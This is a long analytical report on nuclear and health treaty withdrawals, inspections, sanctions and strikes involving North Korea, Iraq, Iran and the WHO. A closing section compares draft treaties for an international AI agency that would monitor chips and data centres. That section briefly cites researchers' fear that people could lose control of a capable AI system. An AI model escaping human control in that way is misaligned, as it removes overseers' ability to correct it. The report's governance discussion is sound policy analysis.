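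The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November without an agreement. *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, as reporting considerable progress on both access and benefits. Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March, before the new deadline of May 2027. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex on time, the Pandemic Agreement is unlikely to enter into force much before 2029, because the WHO's tobacco convention took 21 months from adoption to entry into force and needed only 40 ratifications.

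## North Korea and the right to leave a treaty

Governments kept inspections out of the Pandemic Agreement when they negotiated it. A government that has accepted inspections can still end them by leaving the treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, ten years after inspectors had found signs of hidden plutonium, and it tested a bomb in 2006. No other country has announced that it is leaving the NPT, though Iranian politicians have threatened to do so.

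### What the exit clauses require

Under Article X of the NPT, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain what those events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace most of this wording to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to give reasons and to notify the Security Council, presumably so that the Council could act before the state was free to build a bomb.

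The biological and chemical treaties have nearly the same clause.

| Treaty | Notice | Who must receive it | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | North Korea, though its status is disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | The same | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same, plus the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General | Nobody |

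The chemical treaty adds that a state that leaves must still obey other international law, especially the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using poison gas.

Lawyers disagree about how much these conditions restrict a state. Joyner (2012) counts the NPT among the treaties whose parties may end their obligations unilaterally. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right is not unconditional, and Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call it "qualified". The treaty's text supports both views, because it requires a particular kind of reason, but the withdrawing state "decides" whether that reason exists and nobody has the power under the treaty to overrule that decision.

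### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. During that time it started up a reactor at Yongbyon and nearly finished a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, once, in 1990.

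Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste that separation leaves behind. If both had come from the same batch of fuel, their isotopes would have matched, but they did not. In a briefing to the Security Council, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and waste to two odd gloves (IAEA (1993)). There had to be more plutonium somewhere that matched the waste, and more waste that matched the plutonium.

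Chemists could also estimate when the separation had taken place, because separation removes americium, which then slowly builds up again as one plutonium isotope decays. The analyses pointed to several rounds of separation rather than one, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

North Korea blamed the agency's calculations. In a paper for the treaty's 1995 review conference, it also said its scientists had poured the solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. That could explain some odd waste, but not why the plutonium seemed to come from several rounds of separation.

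Samples from the missing waste could have settled the matter. A government can hide a few kilograms of plutonium in a space the size of a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Producing the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic meters, roughly two-thirds of an Olympic swimming pool.

Satellite photographs showed two places where the waste might be. In September 1992, two IAEA officials had visited one of them, a building near the separation plant, and their hosts had told them it had a single story. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had buried what looked like a waste store, removed the road and planted trees.

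### From the first notice to the 1994 deal

On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both places, the first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea answered that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The IAEA's Board backed Blix and gave him a month to report. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing its supreme interests and an American-South Korean military exercise.

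Britain, Russia and the United States, which keep the official copies of the treaty, questioned whether North Korea's reasons for leaving qualified as extraordinary events. They were right to question this, because if a demand for inspection is a good enough reason to leave, any state can leave as soon as inspectors suspect it of a violation.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to let the inspectors in, but it imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, during talks with the United States. WISE International notes that this was one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

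In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel before inspectors could examine it properly. Fuel that has been in a reactor for eight years contains different isotopes from fuel loaded later, so measurements of selected rods could have shown whether North Korea had secretly replaced the original load. North Korea removed the rods hurriedly and mixed them up, which destroyed most of that evidence. The IAEA's Board suspended non-medical technical help, and North Korea left the agency.

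The American government considered bombing Yongbyon, but feared that North Korea would respond by attacking South Korea. Instead, former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and related plants. In return, it was to receive two nuclear power reactors that were harder to use for making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

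The freeze required less of North Korea (DPRK) than its safeguards agreement already did, so the deal rewarded partial compliance. North Korea still refused to clear up the old discrepancy, and 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main issues, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). But the deal was probably worth the oil, because inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years, North Korea separated no plutonium there during that time, and it never finished the two larger reactors it had been building.

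### The exit and the first test

The deal broke down in October 2002, when American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret program for enriching uranium. The consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries. In December North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Most other governments thought it had to start a new notice period, which would have given the Security Council until April to respond. The Council met on 9 April and could not agree even on a statement. The treaty's members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid.

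Christopher Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, blames China for keeping the UN Security Council from acting until North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* warned that the Council's silence sent a dangerous message to other states thinking of leaving the treaty.

The IAEA had done much of what an inspectorate can do. Within months of its first visit, it used chemical traces to detect a false declaration, and it reported the breach even though it could not prove how much plutonium was missing. It had help from American satellites, however, and American intelligence uncovered the enrichment program. A right to enter more buildings would have made little difference, because North Korea refused to honor the rights the agency already had.

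The governments on the Security Council did much worse, partly because China obstructed action, fearing that harsh sanctions would make the North Korean government collapse. Military action also risked a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Sanctions in 2003 might not have made North Korea disarm, since the much tougher sanctions of later years did not. But they would have had a better chance than the later ones, because North Korea had not yet tested a bomb and had more reason to bargain.

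### Sanctions without their investigators

The Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea within a week of the 2006 test, and widened them as the country tested five more devices between 2009 and 2017. The sanctions now ban North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limit its oil imports and require other countries to send North Korean workers home. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a new deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The Swedish research institute SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads.

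From 2009 a UN panel of eight experts, including one from China and one from Russia, investigated breaches of the sanctions and reported to the Council. On 28 March 2024 thirteen Council members voted to renew the panel and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The veto ended the panel's work, including its investigation of reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

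The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would also take a vote that any permanent member can veto. The Council's sanctions committee still maintains its blacklist. *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) records a change made on 13 November.

Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the UN panel. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report by the team, covers North Korean workers in China, Russia, Africa and elsewhere in Asia. The team combined its members' information with public sources, warned 35 countries in advance that the report would mention North Korean workers on their territory, and printed substantive replies. Russia and China cannot close the team with a veto, but its members are the United States and its partners, so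 the countries it accuses can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN panel.

In October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement of sanctions on North Korea. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A rights group in Seoul claims that the country's banned coal exports have recovered with the help of shipping networks through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The end of the panel and North Korea's closer ties with Russia, which began before the veto, may both have contributed.

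### How to make leaving costly

A working paper for NPT members accepts that each state has a right to withdraw from the treaty. It also says that a withdrawal could threaten international peace, and asks for the consequences to be made clear. Reformers have made four main proposals.

One response to withdrawal is to hold a state responsible for breaches it committed before it left. This is already the general rule in treaty law, and the Security Council affirmed it for the NPT in Resolution 1887 of 2009. North Korea's departure therefore did not excuse its false declaration of 1992. The rule gives other governments a legal basis for penalties but does not make them impose any.

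Suppliers could also demand the return of equipment and material that a state obtained for peaceful use, and the same resolution encouraged them to write this into their export contracts. Such a demand might worry a country with imported power plants. A radioactive reactor is hard to ship back, so in practice suppliers would cut off fuel and spare parts. The demand would have mattered little to North Korea, which built its plutonium reactor itself.

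A third idea is to continue inspections after a state leaves the treaty. A comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lapses when a state leaves the NPT. An older type of agreement covers particular facilities whether or not the state belongs to the treaty, and North Korea had signed one in 1977 for two research installations. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, has argued that states should put their sensitive plants under lasting agreements of this older type. A government could still expel the inspectors, but it could not claim to be acting legally.

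Goldschmidt has also proposed that the Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, so that set measures would follow automatically if a state gave notice of withdrawal after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance. In 2003 China could block action by refusing to agree, whereas under a standing rule it would have needed the consent of the other four permanent members to stop the measures. The rule would be hard to adopt because each of the five can veto it and may have in mind a friendly state it would one day want to protect.

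The main objection to all these proposals is that governments will not join a treaty they cannot safely leave. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that exit clauses work as insurance, letting states accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would. A state might reasonably want that insurance in case a neighbor builds a nuclear weapon.

Defenders of the proposals can reply that almost every country has already joined the NPT, so exit penalties would deter hardly anyone from joining. The penalties could also apply only to states that were in breach when they left, so that a state that had complied could still leave without penalty. This answer is good for the NPT but weaker for a new treaty, whose first members would have to accept the penalties before they knew how fairly the agency would judge them.

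Existing members also have to agree, and many states without nuclear weapons resist new duties while the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals. A paper for the 2015 review conference, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, urged members to reach a consensus on withdrawal. That conference ended without an agreed outcome on anything, as did those of 2022 and 2026. According to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), a key reason in 2026 was that the United States insisted on including a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons and on omitting any condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

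### The American exit from the WHO

The WHO's constitution has no general exit clause, because its founders assumed that cooperation on health would only grow. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid what it owed for the current fiscal year. The other members accepted these terms.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization, and the government gave notice two days later (WHO (2025)). Exactly a year after the notice, the US Department of Health and Human Services declared the exit complete in *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform. The government had already rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations.

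The United States had not paid its WHO dues for 2024 and 2025. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, cites a WHO figure of $260.6 million, while other reports put the debt at about $280 million. The State Department told NPR it would pay nothing before leaving (Michigan Public (2026)). The government maintains that the 1948 terms do not require payment, but this is hard to reconcile with their wording. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor who directs a WHO-affiliated center, calls the departure unlawful but sees nothing to stop it. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says a sovereign country is entitled to leave (Michigan Public (2026)).

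In May 2026 the World Health Assembly decided to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if its debt remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The Assembly thus treated the United States as still a member, but losing the vote would not punish the US government, which has stopped attending.

The loss of money did far more damage. The health department puts recent American payments at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. The United States could have stopped the voluntary part, about 84% of the total, at any time without withdrawing, so a stricter exit clause would have protected only a small share of the WHO's income. The WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and expected to lose 2,371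 of them, about a quarter, by mid-2026 (The Independent (Uganda) (2025)). *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen (2026)) reports that the emergency operations program was short of $553 million.

Argentina gave notice in March 2025 that it was leaving the WHO, although it had reserved no right to do so. It relies on the Vienna Convention on treaty law, which sometimes allows withdrawal from a treaty with no withdrawal clause. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that the WHO's director-general rejected this argument. Argentina wants to stay in the WHO's regional body for the Americas, which helps it buy vaccines cheaply. If it succeeds, other governments may also try to keep the parts of membership they value and drop the rest. An Israeli representative told the WHO's board in February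 2026 that there were strong voices in Israel for leaving too.

The Assembly avoided a ruling. It took note of Argentina's message in May 2026 and resolved that no further action was desirable for now (Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*). It was following its own precedent. When seven Soviet-bloc states walked out in 1949 and 1950, the WHO listed them as inactive members. They came back within a few years and paid only 5% of their back dues, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*. On the same terms, the United States could settle a debt of $280 million for $14 million. These terms make it easy for a member to return, but they also lower the financial cost of leaving.

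## Iraq and Iran: enforcement by the Security Council and by force

North Korea expelled its inspectors and built a bomb while the Security Council hesitated. The Council acted much more forcefully against Iraq, which had just lost a war, and, for a few years, against Iran. Governments also bombed both countries without the Council's approval, and inspectors lost access as a result.

### The terms imposed on Iraq

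In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, under Chapter VII. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range over 150 km, and anything that could help it make a nuclear bomb. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would handle the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA the nuclear one. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

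That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors chasing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. In August the Council gave inspectors the right to immediate access to any place, record or vehicle they chose. They could also fly over the country, and an American U-2 spy plane took photographs for them. Iraq continued to obstruct them. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi guards held 44 of them in the car park for four days for refusing to return the papers.

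### What the inspectors destroyed

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, along with 690 tonnes of chemical agents and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients. It accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. The IAEA had removed the last weapons-usable uranium from Iraq by early 1994. The inspectors eliminated far more of Iraq's chemical weapons than the 1991 bombing had.

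The inspectors also exposed the biological weapons program, mostly through trade records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it admitted putting them into weapons.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Inspectors listed the gaps in Iraq's accounts as "unaccounted for", and politicians often treated them as hidden weapons. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that UNSCOM estimated Iraq could have made 25,000 liters of anthrax. Nine days later the chief inspector, Hans Blix, warned the Council against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed.

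Iraq also had less and less reason to cooperate. The resolution promised to end the oil embargo in return for disarmament, but in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that disarmament would be enough.

### Spies among the inspectors

UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence, equipment and most of its staff. From the mid-1990s it also eavesdropped on Iraqi security units to learn how they moved documents before an inspection. Some of those units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

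In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the inspectors' remote camera system and used it for about three years to spy on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying turned out to be partly true.

On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not fully cooperating. The next day he withdrew his staff on American advice, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing while the Security Council was still discussing his report. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

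The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN. A 0.8% share of Iraq's supervised oil sales paid for the commission. Blix, who ran it, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return.

### Disarmed but not believed

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, after the Council unanimously offered it a "final opportunity" and American troops began to gather nearby. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. It found missiles that exceeded the range limit and destroyed about 70 of them. On 7 March 2003, Blix said he needed months, not years, to finish. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign of a revived nuclear program.

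The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March without the Council's authorization. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles, and that in 1991 it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart work once sanctions ended. American troops did find about 5,000 old chemical munitions, but these were mostly corroded leftovers from before 1991.

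Inspection backed by Chapter VII had disarmed Iraq, though nobody could be sure of it at the time. The inspectors were also better informed than the spy agencies, whose estimates got worse after they lost their sources on the ground in 1998. But the Council could impose these terms only because Iraq had lost a war and all five permanent members then wanted it disarmed. Resolution 687 did not oblige the United States to accept the inspectors' findings.

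### Iran before 2015

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a secret heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it did not have to report Natanz yet, which was probably correct under the pre-1992 reporting rule it still followed. But inspectors soon found clear breaches, including uranium that Iran had imported from China in 1991 and used to test centrifuges.

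The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and between 2006 and 2010 it imposed four rounds of sanctions, with Russian and Chinese support. Iran had 164 linked centrifuges in early 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013. The Council's sanctions may have slowed enrichment but did not stop it. American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks, which roughly halved its oil exports in 2012, probably did more to make it negotiate.

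### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States that for 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67%. It also accepted more inspection than any other country. The IAEA could visit Natanz daily for 15 years, monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years, and follow uranium from the mill for 25 years.

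Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access to a suspicious undeclared site. If they failed, a commission of the seven governments and the European Union had seven days to decide by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had three days to comply. The Western members held exactly five votes, so they could require access without Russia's or China's support. Critics said 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. That was a reasonable concern for computers or explosives tests, but much less so for uranium, which leaves traces for years.

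Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after any of the six governments complained of serious violations, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Iran's friends could not stop the sanctions from returning.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. He reimposed American sanctions, and a year later Iran began exceeding the limits. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% and had ended the extra inspections under the deal.

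### The finding and the first strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Ynet reports that Iran had given no "technically credible answers" about the traces since 2019. Western officials think the traces come from a weapons program that ended in 2003. Some of the leads came from Iranian files that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

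Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Board's finding made the attack easier to justify but did not cause it, since Israel had been preparing for months. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said within days that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran canceled that agreement in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution criticizing Iran.

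### Sanctions without a committee

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed with four votes in favor and nine against, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The Western governments maintain that six older resolutions came back into force on 28 September. Russia and China consider the move invalid and think the Council's work on Iran's nuclear program ended when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

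The mechanism worked as its designers had intended, but it could not make anyone carry out the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee meant to oversee them has no chair and no panel of experts, and that Russia's envoy said Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances". In March 2026 Russia and China tried to keep the committee off the Council's agenda but lost a procedural vote by 11 to 2 (The Express Tribune (2026)). Both countries can still trade with Iran, and the committee has no experts to document that trade.

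### The war of 2026

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at targets including Gulf states.

According to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026) reports heavier fighting in July. Vice President JD Vance had announced that inspectors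 would return, but Iran denied this the next day, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026).

As of early December 2026, inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Since the 2026 war began, they have visited only the power plant at Bushehr. They do not know exactly where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant is. They were due to see it for the first time on the day Israel attacked, but had to cancel the visit.

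The IAEA also cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is, or how much of it survives. It believes more than 200 kg is at one site (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). If enriched further, that amount would be enough for nearly five bombs by the IAEA's measure. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

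The Statute requires the Board to report its 2025 finding to the Security Council, but the Board was slow to do so. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says the Board held off at five meetings to give Iran more time. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy expects no concrete action from the Council because Russia and China can veto it.

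### Obstruction or impossibility?

Western governments blame Iran, and Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, accused it of stonewalling in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*. The four governments point out that Iran's duties still apply in wartime, and that the IAEA sees no technical or nuclear safety reason for inspectors to stay away from the bombed sites. The questions about undeclared sites also arose years before the bombing.

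Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), answers in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that no country can open facilities that are under attack. He cites the rules of treaty law on impossibility and on fundamental changes of circumstances. He also says that the agency left first, for safety reasons, and has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

Iran's conduct between the two wars supports both accounts. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A government set on ending all inspections would have allowed less access. But Iran kept inspectors away from the sites that mattered most, and the claim that it never suspended its duties is hard to reconcile with the law of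 July 2025.

The argument that monitoring is impossible is weakest for written declarations, because Iran could report where its uranium is without admitting anyone. It probably refuses because such a report would also show the United States and Israel where to bomb. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and insisted that its information must not be "misused or exploited". Iran has published no convincing proof that inspectors passed secrets to its enemies, but its fear is not absurd after what happened in Iraq.

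One of the four governments demanding access could remove much of Iran's excuse by promising not to bomb the sites again. Iran has meanwhile added conditions. It wants an agreed procedure for inspections in wartime (Press TV (2026), *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*). It also wants the IAEA to condemn the strikes first (Benari (2026), *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*), which has nothing to do with safety.

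### Talk of leaving and a failed conference

Iranian politicians increasingly question whether to stay in the NPT. In September 2026 lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026), and in November a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Iran has not given formal notice of withdrawal. Another lawmaker, quoted by the Egyptian news site Vetogate, said that senior officials had ruled out leaving and that Iran should leave only once it had a bomb. Staying in the treaty gives Iran a legal argument against the attacks, and announcing withdrawal could lead to new ones.

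The dispute also dominated the NPT's failed review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut his draft from 13 pages to eight to seek consensus. He dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies, apparently because of Russian objections. The United States and Iran still could not agree on the paragraph about Iran, and Viet never put the text forward for adoption.

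The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the American delegate's complaint that Iran had held the other members hostage. But the five recognized nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The lack of consensus does not change anyone's legal duties, but it meant that members could not jointly condemn either Iran's non-compliance or the bombing of inspected plants. The next review conference is not until 2031.

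### Reports followed by bombs

On three occasions the bombing began within a day or so of an adverse report or finding.

| Date | What the inspectors or the Board reported | Military action | Access afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Iraq was not fully cooperating | American and British bombing the next day | None for almost four years |
| March 2003 | No sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear program; months of work left | American-led invasion 13 days later | Inspectors had to leave |
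| June 2025 | Iran was in non-compliance | Israeli attack the next day | None to the bombed sites |
| February 2026 | The IAEA could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching | American and Israeli attack the next day | Bushehr only |

The timing makes the inspectors seem more influential than they were, since the attackers had already made their plans, and in 2003 a fairly reassuring report did not prevent a war. Inspectors who softened their findings to keep the peace would soon lose their credibility and might still not prevent a war. But a government that sees this pattern has a reason to tell inspectors as little as possible.

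Threats of force have sometimes helped inspectors, as in Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2013, but bombing has mostly hindered their work. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also caused the agency to lose track of a uranium stockpile it had been checking regularly. Whether the strikes were worthwhile depends on how much of the uranium survived and whether Iran can still enrich it in secret, and nobody outside Iran seems to know.

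A country that lists its nuclear plants for the IAEA gets no binding promise that other governments will not use the list to choose targets, although the agency's members have declared in general terms that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. India and Pakistan have a partial remedy. In 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The exchanges have continued through several crises, though each country also has nuclear weapons to deter the other.

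## Draft treaties for an international AI agency

Some researchers want governments to give an international agency lists of their data centers, much as India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear installations. Data centers are buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The researchers fear that someone could use a very capable AI system to make biological weapons, or that people could lose control of the system. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful systems. Several groups have since drafted or outlined treaties that borrow from the nuclear and chemical inspectorates.

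### Chips in the place of uranium

A developer trains an AI system by running a calculation on thousands of specialized chips, usually for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Systems trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable, so the total is a rough early sign of danger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

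Training a system on that scale requires a large stock of chips, so inspectors could monitor the chips as the IAEA monitors enriched uranium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

The description fits the largest projects well. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 58,000 American homes, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite. Few companies can supply the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium, some of which gets stuck in the pipes of processing plants.

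### Three drafts

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI development could continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test some AI models, would choose a FLOP threshold and examine every model above it. Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold open, and the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

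The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wants to stop anyone from building it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out the terms, though MIRI offers the text as an illustration and describes its numbers as guesses.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, outlines a treaty that would leave detailed duties to later protocols. The first protocol would cover safety and sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Governments could regulate systems with negligible risks as they liked, and would license those with manageable risks under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop riskier systems, and nobody could develop systems with unacceptable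 risks.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI's draft | CIGI's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a threshold that the institutes set | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is banned; runs from 10²² FLOP need advance notice | Scientists' assessment of the risk |
| What inspectors check | Models, developers' security and management, chip sales, data centers | Every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, chip factories, some research | Developers, computing companies and AI facilities |
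| Who decides | AI safety institutes | A council of 15 states, mostly by simple majority | A political council, advised by scientists |
| Penalty | Governments must pause the project; none specified for a government that refuses | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack | Sanctions, which the council would choose |

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the easiest of the three to start because it builds on existing institutes. But Scholefield and colleagues note that the institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, so each country would have to accept the others' results. For example, the United States and China would each have to rely on the other's institute to judge the other's companies. The only other reassurance would come from international inspectors, who are just a possibility.

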